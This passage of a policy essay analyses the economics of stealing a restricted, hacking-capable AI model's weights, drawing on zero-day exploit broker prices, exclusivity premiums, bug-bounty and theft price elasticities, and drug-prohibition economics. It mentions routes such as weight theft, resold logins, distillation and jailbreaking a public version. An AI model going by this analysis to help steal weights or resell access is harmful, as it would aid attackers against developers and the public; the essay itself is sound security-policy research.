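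Buyers of the information in the paper also don't mind if others have it, whereas the buyer of a hacking model may want exclusive use, because each extra user makes defenders more likely to notice the attacks and fix the flaws. Such a buyer has a reason not to resell, which would keep the price up. Ali and colleagues mention earlier work that found this effect. The thief could also keep the weights and sell only the model's answers. No buyer would then become a rival seller, but the thief would have to pay for the computers and run a service that investigators could look for.

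Restricting access might raise what the first buyer will pay for stolen weights, but the first sale begins to destroy the scarcity that made the price high. This weakens the case that scarcity makes weights profitable to steal.

### Thieves who want something else

A state that steals weights may not intend to sell them. V is then whatever its government would give up to have the model. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The $0.4 million attempt in the invented example would be at most 0.1 per cent of that. For a state, the main constraint is more likely to be the time of its best teams, since RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out their most elaborate operations infrequently. Restriction therefore matters if it makes a model a higher priority for those teams.

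The same goes for state-backed distillation, if the US agencies are right about it. In a September advisory quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, they described copying as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Companies pursuing a national strategy may keep copying even when a single campaign doesn't pay for itself.

A state may also respond less to a higher V because it has other ways to get what it wants. In Commey's model, the effort outsiders put into getting a capability rises with the value of access and falls with its cost, but that effort achieves less for someone who would have the capability soon anyway. At Commey's assumed discount rate, the first bit of effort is worth about 5.6 times as much to someone who would otherwise wait five years on average as to someone who would wait about one. By this reasoning, a country with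 strong AI companies has less reason to chase a restricted model than a country without any, though it probably also has better hackers.

The formula also covers hobbyists, because Becker counts an offender's income as "monetary plus psychic", and fun is psychic income. Restriction may create part of the reward for people like the group that got into Mythos Preview, if they enjoy having something others can't get. Ehrlich treats an offence with no material gain as something the offender gets in exchange for effort and the risk of punishment, and expects fewer such offences when more effort or risk is involved. Hobbyists who value a model only for fun might therefore give up after a modest increase in risk, whereas a spy agency would not.

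### Payoff, attempts and harm

The formula gives the payoff for one attempt. Becker treats this payoff, the number of offences and the harm they do as separate quantities, but arguments about restricted models often confuse them.

RAND's estimates of what attackers can do also apply to a single operation, and the report warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3 per cent chance of success, there is about an even chance that at least one of 23 will succeed. So a developer cares about the number of attempts as well as p.

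A higher expected gain doesn't necessarily lead to more successful thefts. In the invented case where p falls from 5 to 4 per cent, the expected gain per attempt rises by 60 per cent, but each attempt is a fifth less likely to succeed. Successful thefts therefore increase only if attempts rise by more than 25 per cent. That requires attempts to rise by more than about 0.4 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the expected gain, a ratio economists call an elasticity. If thieves respond less than that, restriction reduces thefts even though it raises the expected gain.

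Ehrlich explains why attempts might rise even if existing thieves ignore the change. People differ in how much they must stand to gain before they will break the law, so a higher payoff draws in people for whom the old one was slightly too low. But the size of this response can't be assumed to match that for burglary. The economists MacLeod and Rivera find that people's response to deterrence varies considerably with context, and far fewer people are able to steal model weights than to commit a burglary.

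The harm from a theft can be very different from the thief's gain. A hobbyist may get a lot of pleasure from a stolen login and hurt nobody, while a criminal who makes $100,000 from ransom payments may shut down a hospital. Harm also depends on how many flaws defenders have fixed by the time the thief starts work.

Commey's model separates harm from the effort needed to obtain a capability, and well-equipped adversaries from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. It compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and either hosts the model or limits who can use it. The other three involve releasing the weights. Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5 per cent of the combinations where opportunists did the least damage, and in 38.2 per cent of those where they did the most. These shares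 depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. But they show how much the choice of policy can depend on attackers who would download a free model and would never try to steal one. The calculation of a thief's expected gain leaves those attackers out.

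## What exploit prices say about the value of exclusive hacking ability

Nobody has publicly documented a sale of stolen model weights, so there is no market price for V, the value of what a thief takes. The closest thing with a price record is the zero-day exploit, a secret way into a computer. Governments have bought these since at least 2006, and part of what they pay for is that hardly anyone else has the same one. If scarcity makes hacking ability more valuable, exploit prices should show by how much.

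### What brokers advertise

Until 2015, exploit brokers mostly kept their prices private. That year one of them, Zerodium, published a list of the most it would pay. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* gave maximums of $80,000 for an attack on the Chrome browser and $100,000 for one on an Android phone. Press reports of the maximum for an iPhone attack range from $150,000 to $500,000. Zerodium would buy only exploits that the finder sold to nobody else.

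The largest sums on later lists are for zero-click chains, which are series of exploits that together take over a device without the owner tapping on anything.

| Date | Broker | Highest advertised price for hacking a phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $100,000 (Android) |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million (iPhone), up from $1.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million (Android), $2 million (iPhone) |
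| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million (either) |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million (either) |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million (iPhone), $5 million (Android) |
| Spring 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million (iPhone), $5 million (Android) |

Zerodium raised its prices in January 2019 (Schneier, *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*), and that September Android exploits overtook iPhone exploits in price for the first time (Paganini, 2019). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives 2024 prices from Dubai-based Crowdfense, and ForkLog's *The zero-day market* has the most recent prices. CPO Magazine covered the offer from Operation Zero, a Russian exploit buyer.

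*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) estimates that brokers' advertised prices grew about 44 per cent a year, a rate at which prices double in just under two years.

### What sellers get

All these figures are maximums, and a broker has good reasons to set them high. A high maximum attracts people who find vulnerabilities and brings free press coverage, but it doesn't oblige the broker to pay that much. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the hosts asked the exploit developer Mark Dowd about one of his slides, which said that "up to" is an important qualifier in Zerodium's price list.

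Operation Zero's $20 million offer had a minimum of $200,000, which CPO Magazine considered much closer to the usual price of a phone exploit. According to ForkLog, the firm paid $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each, for eight exploits that Peter Williams stole from an American defence contractor. Those exploits may not have been the kinds that command the top price, and a thief has little bargaining power.

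Anyone can publish a price list, so advertised exploit prices may not reflect what exploits sell for. Krebs (2026), in *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup*, found that two convicted felons with a history of fake intelligence companies were running IRIS C2, which advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million.

Sellers of exploits rarely describe their deals. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) is an exception. Miller, a former employee of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005. After the NSA cleared him to sell it, one government organisation offered $10,000. He asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. But the second buyer wanted the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, and after two weeks of testing it still could not tell whether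 it would. Miller, who had already handed over the code, settled for $50,000 without that condition. He later thought the price might have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

His next attempt, in 2007, earned nothing. An acquaintance had found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, and the offers started at $5,000. The two had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when they learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after the acquaintance found it.

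The best record of what a buyer pays for exploits comes from Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold surveillance software to governments. In 2015 intruders leaked its email archive, and Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, went through its dealings with exploit sellers. The firm bought three Adobe Flash exploits from a Russian freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. It paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit after the seller asked for $100,000. It bargained another seller down from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit but seems not to have bought it.

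Tsyrklevich warns that sellers gain by asking high prices and that many exploits on offer never sell. Hacking Team was also a second-tier customer, and many established sellers would deal only with governments, so its prices probably understate what the best exploits sold for.

Prices on criminal forums are even less reliable. The security firm Kaspersky counted 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Exploits that let an attacker run code on a remote machine averaged $100,000, but Kaspersky could not easily confirm that any of them worked, and scams were common. Even Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

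Recorded exploit sales have mostly brought in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, while price lists advertise millions. One of the largest was in 2016, when the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way into a locked iPhone, as The Washington Post reported in 2021. Larger sales may well have gone unreported, since the governments that could afford them are good at keeping them secret.

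### The price of being the only buyer

Hacking Team's emails also show what sellers charged for the same kind of exploit with and without exclusive rights, which is the most direct published measure of a scarcity premium. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale. The broker Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, a premium of 25 per cent.

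Both premiums come from asking prices. Hacking Team always bought Toropov's cheaper, non-exclusive version, and it negotiated over the Firefox exploit for so long that the broker sold that exploit to someone else. The emails therefore contain no proof that anyone paid triple for exclusivity.

The premium also partly compensates the seller for giving up every later sale. Toropov's multiple makes sense if he expected to sell each exploit to about three customers, and Tsyrklevich infers that he resold them often. By the same reasoning, the Firefox broker expected only about a one-in-four chance of a second sale. A low premium may just mean that few other people wanted the exploit.

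Sellers also can't prove that they have kept a promise of exclusivity. Miller pointed out that a seller still knows about the flaw after the sale, and that a buyer would find it extremely hard to prove that the seller had resold it. Buyers who doubt the promise will pay less for it, so these premiums may understate what real exclusivity is worth. Anyone buying stolen weights would similarly doubt a thief's promise not to sell them to others.

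### Why buyers want exclusivity

Buyers want exclusivity because using an exploit can reveal it to others. ForkLog explains that when intelligence services use a zero-day, others can intercept, analyse and copy the code. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* argues that non-exclusive sales make early discovery more likely and push owners to use an exploit before they lose it. Some buyers told Reuters, in a report quoted by Cyber Defense Magazine, that the price depends on how long the flaw is likely to stay exclusive.

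Hacking Team's payment terms follow the same logic. It paid Toropov about half the price at once and the rest over the next two months, and it would stop paying if the software's maker patched the flaw. Adobe patched the flaw used by his third exploit within a month, so he supplied another exploit free. The other two lasted about a year and a half, although he had sold them without exclusivity. The first cost Hacking Team $45,000, or roughly $2,500 for each month it worked.

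The value of exclusivity depends on who else is looking for the same flaw. Suppose each holder of an exploit has a 2 per cent chance each month of revealing it by using it, and outsiders may also find the flaw independently.

| Chance per month that outsiders find the flaw | Average life with one holder | Average life with three holders | How much longer a sole holder can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
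| 0% | 50 months | 17 months | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 8.5 months | 6.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 3.2 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 times |

The chances are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If no outsiders are looking for the flaw, a sole holder can use the exploit almost three times as long as one of three holders. If outsiders are likely to find the flaw anyway, excluding other customers adds very little time. Exclusive ownership is therefore worth less if public AI models can find the same flaws, even to a buyer who never shares anything.

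Some buyers care less about exclusivity than others. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in the Atlantic Council report *Crash (exploit) and burn*, finds that US buyers favour expensive, "exquisite" zero-days, while China's buying works differently. Criminals seem to care even less about exclusivity. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, found that prices in a Russian criminal market were equal to or above those in legitimate markets. Colyer (2017), in a summary with the same title, explains that a criminal seller does better by selling an exploit to several buyers than by selling it once to a legitimate one. A thief who sold access to a hacking model might likewise earn more from many customers than from one who paid for secrecy.

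### Why the prices rose

Exclusivity can't explain why prices rose from $100,000 to millions. Zerodium required exclusive sales both in 2015, when it offered $100,000 for an Android attack, and in 2019, when it offered $2.5 million for one.

Exploit prices rose mainly because phones became harder to break into. CERT-EU (2019), the team that handles cyberattacks on the European Union's institutions, thought that Android's improving security and the release of Android 10 had probably caused the increase. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the industry who also blame the growing complexity of exploits and the time it takes to write them. Demand and competition contributed too, and ForkLog describes newer brokers with more money outbidding Zerodium.

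In the same list that raised the Android price, Zerodium cut its price for a one-click iPhone exploit, which requires the owner to tap a link, from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that iOS exploits had "flooded" the market, according to 9to5Mac (2019). The price of a zero-click iPhone chain stayed at $2 million, so the larger supply lowered only the price of the easier exploit.

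Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compares several countries' price lists and finds that flaws in edge devices, the machines that connect an organisation's network to the internet, are cheap for the access they give, so usefulness alone doesn't set the price.

Exploit prices support both sides of the argument about restricting models. If difficulty makes hacking ability expensive, then the price of a stolen model depends mostly on how long rivals need to build an equal one. Restricting access affects this only by making distillation harder. But the iPhone price cut supports the LessWrong commenter who expects wide release to make a model's exploits cheap. More supply did lower the price, though only for the kind of exploit that had become plentiful.

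### Whether AI has moved prices

AI has already made it much cheaper to find flaws. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. No model could find it in May 2026, but one did for $43 in July and one did for $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in the result, and finding one known flaw is easier than searching for unknown ones.

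Public models can also help with the harder work of building an exploit chain. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security firm XBOW used one to combine three Chrome flaws into a chain that could run code on Windows. The work took six days. Google has since fixed all three flaws.

Even so, Crowdfense's top phone prices in spring 2026 were the same as in 2024. This is weak evidence that AI hasn't affected the market, because the 2026 prices date from soon after the Mythos announcement and brokers may leave old lists up. When Operation Zero made its $20 million offer, it claimed that competitors hadn't updated their advertised prices for some time and were already paying more. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security firm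 BI.ZONE covering January to October 2026, but gives no prices. It does report that some sellers closed a deal in under six hours, so buyers have not lost interest.

Easier discovery of software flaws may push exploit prices in both directions. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026 and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Software makers can fix flaws once they are disclosed, so AI is adding to the supply of flaws while using up the stock of secret ones.

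d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, who works at a small security firm in New York, has a name for an exploit in software that AI models search heavily. It is a "half-day", because its maker still doesn't know about it but probably soon will. d'Antoine expects half-days to be more volatile than ordinary zero-days. The market could quickly have too many or too few of them, and a buyer might find that a rival already owns the same one.

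Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports of flaws to become cheap, while working exploit chains stay expensive because buyers pay for reliability, stealth and exclusive use. An Anthropic experiment illustrates the gap. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in all, produced two crude Firefox exploits that worked only in a test version with some of the browser's defences removed.

### From one exploit to a model that makes them

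An exploit works against a specific target, whereas a model can produce new exploits. Multiplying the number of exploits a stolen model could produce by the price of one exploit is a poor way to estimate the model's value.

Brokers pay millions for working exploit chains, but most of what a model produces is individual flaws. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that found several dozen flaws. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that this is at most about $420 to $830 per flaw, not counting the cost of checking the flaws or finding out which are exploitable. A large price gap between a flaw and a working chain means that turning flaws into chains is difficult. A model that could do this reliably would be worth far more than one that only finds flaws, but it would also make chains less scarce.

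There are also few rich buyers. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a budget of $30 million, enough to pay for six iPhone exploit chains at $5 million each. A thief selling dozens would soon run out of customers at that price, and each sale would make the next chain less rare.

A thief would also have to pay to run the model, whereas an exploit costs almost nothing to run. At Lambert's estimate of $10,000 a day for chips, the thief would spend about $300,000 a month. Two sales a month at the price Williams got would cover that, but finding buyers may be harder, since Hacking Team paid Toropov for only three exploits in about eighteen months.

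A state that steals a model could spend less on exploits. If the model gave it six phone chains a year, it would save $30 million or more at Crowdfense's prices, or about $1 million at the price Operation Zero paid Williams. This thirtyfold gap is much larger than either of the exclusivity premiums in Hacking Team's emails. Whether theft appears to pay at all therefore depends heavily on whether one uses the advertised prices or the recorded sales.

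The premiums are more useful for judging whether restriction makes theft more attractive, because the break-even rule depends only on ratios. The thief in the earlier example had a 5 per cent chance of stealing a model on general sale. If restriction raised the model's value by 25 per cent, the Firefox premium, theft would become less attractive once that chance fell below 4 per cent. If restriction tripled the value, as in Toropov's prices, the chance would have to fall below about 1.7 per cent.

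Even the lower premium may be too high for a model with a public version. An exclusive exploit has one owner, but if someone stole Mythos 5, hundreds of vetted organisations would already have the same abilities and be using them to find and fix flaws. General sale would add to that competition only if customers could jailbreak Fable 5, so the premium applies only to the extent that they can.

Exploit prices are a much poorer guide to the value of a model with no public version, such as Mythos Preview before Fable 5 went on sale. A thief would also gain the model's ordinary abilities, which exploit brokers have never had to price.

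## Do higher rewards bring more finders and more thieves?

Restricting a model can make it more valuable to thieves, but this leads to more thefts only if thieves respond to the higher value. Nobody has measured how potential thieves of AI models respond to money, but economists have measured the responses of bounty hunters, who look for software flaws in return for rewards, and of thieves who steal goods to resell. They express the response as an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2, for example, means that a 10 per cent higher reward brings 2 per cent more reports of flaws.

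### What bounties buy

Software makers pay bug bounties to people who report flaws to them. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made the first academic estimate of how much the size of the bounty affects the number of valid reports. They used records of more than 50,000 valid reports, from August 2014 to January 2020, from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms and where Ng worked. They related each programme's monthly number of valid reports to the size of its bounties, controlling for factors such as the programme's age and the company's industry, revenue and fame.

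Sridhar and Ng also had to account for reverse causation. For example, a company that gets many reports will take longer to fix each flaw, so a simple comparison could make slow repairs appear to attract reports. To avoid this, they used each programme's repair times from three months earlier.

The estimated elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month. Doubling its bounties would bring in roughly one more report every two months. Sridhar and Ng conclude that bounty hunters work mostly for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or a wish to help. They think the true elasticity is probably higher, because their data did not record how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn more but are harder to find, so months with high average bounties may also be months with few reports.

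According to figures in Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), the top 1 per cent of bounty hunters averaged 1.17 flaws a month and $16,544 a year. The security firm guessed that most of them had ordinary security jobs and hunted bounties on the side.

Google came closer to running an experiment in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 after barely changing its rewards since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

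| Distinct flaws per month | January 2023 to June 2024 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| In systems with global impact | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The average payment rose by 177 per cent and the number of flaws by 37 per cent, which gives an elasticity of 0.21, just above the HackerOne range. The elasticity for severe flaws was only slightly higher, at about 0.25. For reports of exceptional quality it was above 1, so their number grew by a larger percentage than the rewards did. That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on about 27 such reports before the increase and 34 after.

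Other things could explain part of the change. Google's cloud products got their own programme in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues left those products out, the total no longer rose, although the number of valuable flaws still did. In two Google programmes with unchanged reward tables, the number of flaws rose much less, from 14.9 to 16.5 a month. The comparison stops at the end of 2024 because AI tools for finding flaws became popular in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

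After rewards rose, about as many new people joined each month as before, and most of them never found a real flaw, but a few were extremely productive. Established hunters found no more flaws than expected, but they focused on the valuable ones. Similarly, HackerOne's programme managers had told Sridhar and Ng that beginners want exposure and care little about price, while the best hackers have other offers and care more.

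An elasticity of 0.2 for all reports is therefore a poor guide to how experts respond to rewards, and experts are the people a developer would worry about most. The top 7 per cent of HackerOne's hackers submitted nearly 40 per cent of its valid reports.

### Why a bounty can't simply outbid a broker

If rewards attract experts, software makers could try to outbid exploit brokers. Google's new top reward is a small fraction of the millions that brokers advertise for a way into a phone. But brokers want only a narrow set of flaws, whereas a bounty programme pays for many kinds and must also pay people who would have reported their flaws without a reward.

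Google paid about $53,000 a month for 35 flaws before it raised its rewards in July 2024, and about $202,000 a month for 48 afterwards. The 13 extra flaws therefore cost about $11,500 each, nearly three times the new average reward. Most of the extra money went on flaws that Google would have got for less.

A software maker can't easily tell which finders are tempted to sell to a broker, so it can't offer a higher price only to them. A broker can also raise its offer, because its customers pay to use the flaw, while the software maker pays only to remove it. Brokers pay their highest prices for working exploit chains, while most bounty reports describe a single flaw.

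The outside price may already affect which flaws people report. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suggested that flaws in social networks go to bounty programmes because stolen logins sell for little, while a flaw in a bank is easy to turn into money. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than those in most other industries, but the estimate is uncertain and banks may have fewer flaws to report. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a firm that sets its bounty knowing that some hackers might misuse the flaw for gain.

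All this applies to someone who finds a zero-day with a restricted model and could either report it for a bounty or sell it to a broker. Higher bounties might persuade some finders to report, but no plausible bounty would match the top broker prices.

### How thieves follow prices

Ordinary thieves respond to prices more strongly than bounty hunters do. In *The Changing Returns to Crime*, Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019) used London police records from 2002 to 2012, which list the type of every item stolen. They matched 44 types of goods, from bicycles to audio players, to monthly prices in British shops. They then compared each type with itself over time, so that lasting differences between goods, such as how easy they are to carry off, could not affect the result.

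When a good became 10 per cent more expensive, thefts of it rose by 3.5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.35. About half of this response came in the same month and nearly all within three months. Victims might be more likely to report the theft of something expensive, which would exaggerate the effect. Draca and colleagues checked this against a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police, and found slightly higher elasticities.

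Prices and thefts can also rise together because a good has become popular, as smartphones did. To rule this out, the study used metals. World markets set the price of copper, so demand in China can raise it without putting more copper on London's streets. Thieves responded far more strongly to metal prices, with an elasticity of 1.49 for metals in general and 1.81 for copper. Over the decade, the price of scrap copper rose by 14 per cent a year and copper thefts by almost 27 per cent a year.

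Other studies of metal theft found responses of a similar size. Brabenec and Montag (2016), in *Criminals and the Price System*, analysed Czech police records of 44,613 crimes involving metals such as copper and aluminium between 2003 and 2012, and estimated a long-run elasticity between 1 and 1.5. Damage above 5,000 crowns, about $200, can turn a minor offence into a recorded crime, so a higher copper price could raise the count without any more thefts. But a theft that involves a break-in counts as a crime whatever the damage, and they used this to check that the threshold was not producing their result. For stolen cargo, *Criminals' Response To Changing Crime Lucre*, published in *Economic Inquiry*, reports an elasticity of 1.225 over seven months.

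The most recent study concerns catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust fumes and contain platinum, palladium and rhodium. In 2019 China announced stricter limits on car emissions, and carmakers needed more of these metals. Between the start of 2019 and 2021 the price of palladium doubled and that of rhodium quadrupled. Thieves in the United States began sawing converters off parked cars, and mostly stopped when prices fell.

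Foong, Machin and Sandi (2025), in *Crime and Prices*, followed this boom and bust in American police data from 2015 to 2023. They estimated an elasticity of 0.45 to 0.89 nationally and 0.22 to 0.73 when they compared counties over time. The police data cover thefts of all car parts, so the response of converter thefts alone was probably greater. Stickle (2024) reported that converter thefts rose by 1,788 per cent between 2019 and 2022, based on police reports and social media complaints in eight Californian cities.

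Foong and colleagues also found that thefts rose steeply in counties that had a scrap or used-parts dealer and hardly at all in counties that had none. Between 2021 and 2023, many states made it harder for dealers to buy converters, for instance by limiting cash payments or requiring dealers to record the seller's identity. After these laws, thefts fell further in the counties with dealers than in those without, by about a quarter of their level before the boom. So a high price did little to encourage theft unless the thief had somewhere nearby to sell.

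### A 50 per cent rise in the payoff

Suppose outsiders make 20 serious attempts a year to steal a model, and restriction raises the value of a stolen copy by 50 per cent. If model thieves respond to price as London's thieves did across the 44 goods, attempts rise by about 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 per cent, or three or four more a year. This multiplication is only approximate for such a large change, but it is good enough to compare the estimates.

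| Whose behaviour | Elasticity | Extra attempts a year, on top of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne bounty hunters | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 to 2 |
| Google bounty hunters, all flaws | 0.21 | 2 |
| London thieves, 44 goods | 0.35 | 3 to 4 |
| US car-part thieves, national estimate | 0.45 to 0.89 | 4 to 9 |
| Czech metal thieves | 1 to 1.5 | 10 to 15 |
| Cargo thieves | 1.2 | 12 |
| London copper thieves | 1.8 | 18 |

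In the earlier invented example, the same 50 per cent rise in value came with a fall in the chance of success from 5 to 4 per cent. Before the change, twenty attempts a year at 5 per cent produce one theft on average. After it, the London elasticity of 0.35 would give 23.5 attempts at 4 per cent, or 0.94 thefts a year. The copper elasticity would give 38 attempts and about 1.5 thefts.

The dividing line in this example is an elasticity of 0.5. The earlier figure of about 0.4 was for the response to the thief's expected gain, which rose by 60 per cent, whereas these studies measure the response to the value of the loot. Bounty hunters and ordinary London thieves are below the line, and metal and cargo thieves are above it. If restriction cut the chance of success to 3 per cent, the line would rise to about 1.3, and only the most responsive metal thieves would be above it.

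This assumes that thieves notice the higher value but not the better security. If they noticed both, attempts would rise by less.

### Who would respond

Which of these elasticities is the best guide depends on what is being stolen and by whom.

**Few outsiders could take the weights.** The studies of theft average over thousands of crimes, but a 17.5 per cent increase among five capable groups might mean one more attempt or none. New groups would also struggle to form in time. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, said that a hacker needs at least two to three years to earn a top reputation, and a restricted model may have an open-weight equivalent long before then. Skills don't transfer easily either. Very few of Google's bounty hunters moved between its programmes, which cover different software.

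Still, a small pool can respond strongly if its members change targets. Google's established bug hunters did this when rewards for valuable flaws rose, and a ransomware gang could do the same. Draca and colleagues note that a rise in the price of one good has an uncertain effect on total crime, because thieves may be switching from something else. Even if total crime did not rise, an AI developer would face more theft attempts if thieves switched to its model.

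AI could also increase the number of capable attackers. All the bounty data predate the widespread use of AI tools for finding flaws, and the hacker in Addis Ababa relied heavily on commercially available models. If models can replace some of the years of training, the number of people able to try to steal the weights may respond more to money than it used to.

**State hacking services** don't fit this kind of calculation well. Their hackers are salaried and work on assigned targets, so they earn no more for stealing a model that is worth 50 per cent more. The response would come from officials, who might move the model up their teams' target list or ask for a larger budget. None of these studies measures how governments make that choice, and there is no good reason to think that governments respond to a higher value as strongly as copper thieves do.

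Insiders and people with ordinary logins may respond most to higher rewards. Like metal thieves, they don't need rare skills, and what they could steal is within reach. Someone who already has a login can sell it in an afternoon. There are also a lot of these people, possibly thousands, if the security chief who commented on the Mythos Preview break-in was right about how many people the first 40 companies brought in.

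They have more to lose than metal thieves, because the developer knows who holds each account, while a copper thief is anonymous. Legal pay also matters. In the London data, a 10 per cent rise in the wages of the lowest-paid workers was associated with a fall of just under 2 per cent in thefts, about half the size of the effect of prices. A login that has become 50 per cent more valuable is therefore more likely to tempt a short-term contractor at a partner company than a well-paid engineer.

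Like converters, these people would need a buyer. Logins already have an underground market and exploits have brokers, but stolen weights have no known market. An employee who copied them would have to find a customer, perhaps a foreign government, without attracting attention. A higher price would therefore do less to tempt someone who could copy the weights than someone with a login or an unpatched flaw to sell.

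## What prohibition does to prices and criminal income

Thieves selling bicycles or copper pipe have to undercut legal shops, but thieves selling a restricted model to people who fail the developer's checks have no legal competitors. In that respect the model resembles an illegal drug, and economists have long studied how bans affect drug prices and dealers' incomes.

### Charging for risk

In 1986 the American drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that dealers, who are in business to make money, pass on to their customers whatever costs the police impose. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates the argument with newer data. If the police seize a third of all drugs, dealers have to ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users buy, and the price has to cover the half kilogram that is seized. Dealers also expect extra money,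 called a risk premium, for the chance of going to prison or getting shot, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than builders because their work is riskier.

Compensation for risk can make up most of an illegal drug's price. In Caulkins and Reuter's breakdown of what American users paid for cocaine in 1990, the drug's wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1 per cent, compensation for the risk of prison for 24 per cent, and compensation for physical danger for 33 per cent. Another 12 per cent paid for smuggling, and most of that was also compensation for risk. FedEx would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50, while the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same route.

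These shares are estimates, because nobody can observe a risk premium directly. *The Risks and Rewards of Criminal Activity* (1986) reached a similar estimate with a different method. It used a survey of young black Americans in inner cities, who reported their earnings from crime and how likely they thought arrest, conviction and prison were. On average, compensation for those three risks made up between half and two-thirds of their criminal income.

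Only sellers who avoid capture keep the premium. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) points out that harsher punishment makes these sellers richer. In an invented example, each seller spends $100 on a batch of drugs. The police catch one seller in five, confiscate the batch and impose a punishment as bad as losing another $100. Competition pushes the price down until sellers break even on average, which here is $150 a batch. The four who get away make $50 each, and the fifth loses $200. If the punishment doubles to $200, the break-even price rises to $175. The four now make $75 each, and the fifth loses $300.

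Sellers still break even on average, but a seller the police can't reach would make $75 on every batch instead of $50. Harsher American sentences should likewise raise profits for people who resell stolen access to AI models from countries that won't arrest them, as long as enough of their competitors live within reach of American police.

### When criminals earn more

A higher price also drives some buyers away. Whether sellers as a group take in more money depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall for each one per cent rise in price.

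| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in sales | Change in sellers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −10% | +8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) |
| 1.5 | +20% | −30% | −16% (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84) |

Tougher enforcement raises dealers' total income only when the price elasticity of demand is below about 1. Becker and colleagues report that estimates for illegal drugs centre on about 0.5, so enforcement should raise that income. They warn that none of the estimates is reliable, because data on illegal sales are scarce, and that addicts probably respond more to price in the long run than the short run.

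Income here means revenue, not profit. In a competitive market, the extra revenue pays for hiding from the police, replacing seized goods and compensating people for risk. A ban can therefore reduce drug use and still draw more people and money into the drug trade, without making the average dealer better off.

Demand is inelastic when buyers have no good substitute. A criminal who could do almost as well with an open-weight model would stop paying for stolen access if the price rose much, while a group that needs the best model would pay more. No one seems to have estimated how elastic demand is for hacking models, and it probably varies a lot between buyers.

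The theory is mainly about the costs that enforcement imposes on illegal sellers, but restricting a model also removes the legal seller. If anyone can buy an account from the developer, nobody will pay more than the official price for a stolen one, unless it does something the official one does not. Without legal accounts, that limit disappears. Black-market income then rises even if demand is elastic, because buyers are willing to pay more and the thief's costs are the same. The monitoring that comes with restriction does raise the thief's costs, and whether this raises or lowers criminal income depends on the elasticity of demand. A public version such as Fable 5 keeps some of the limit on prices.

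### What drug bans did to prices

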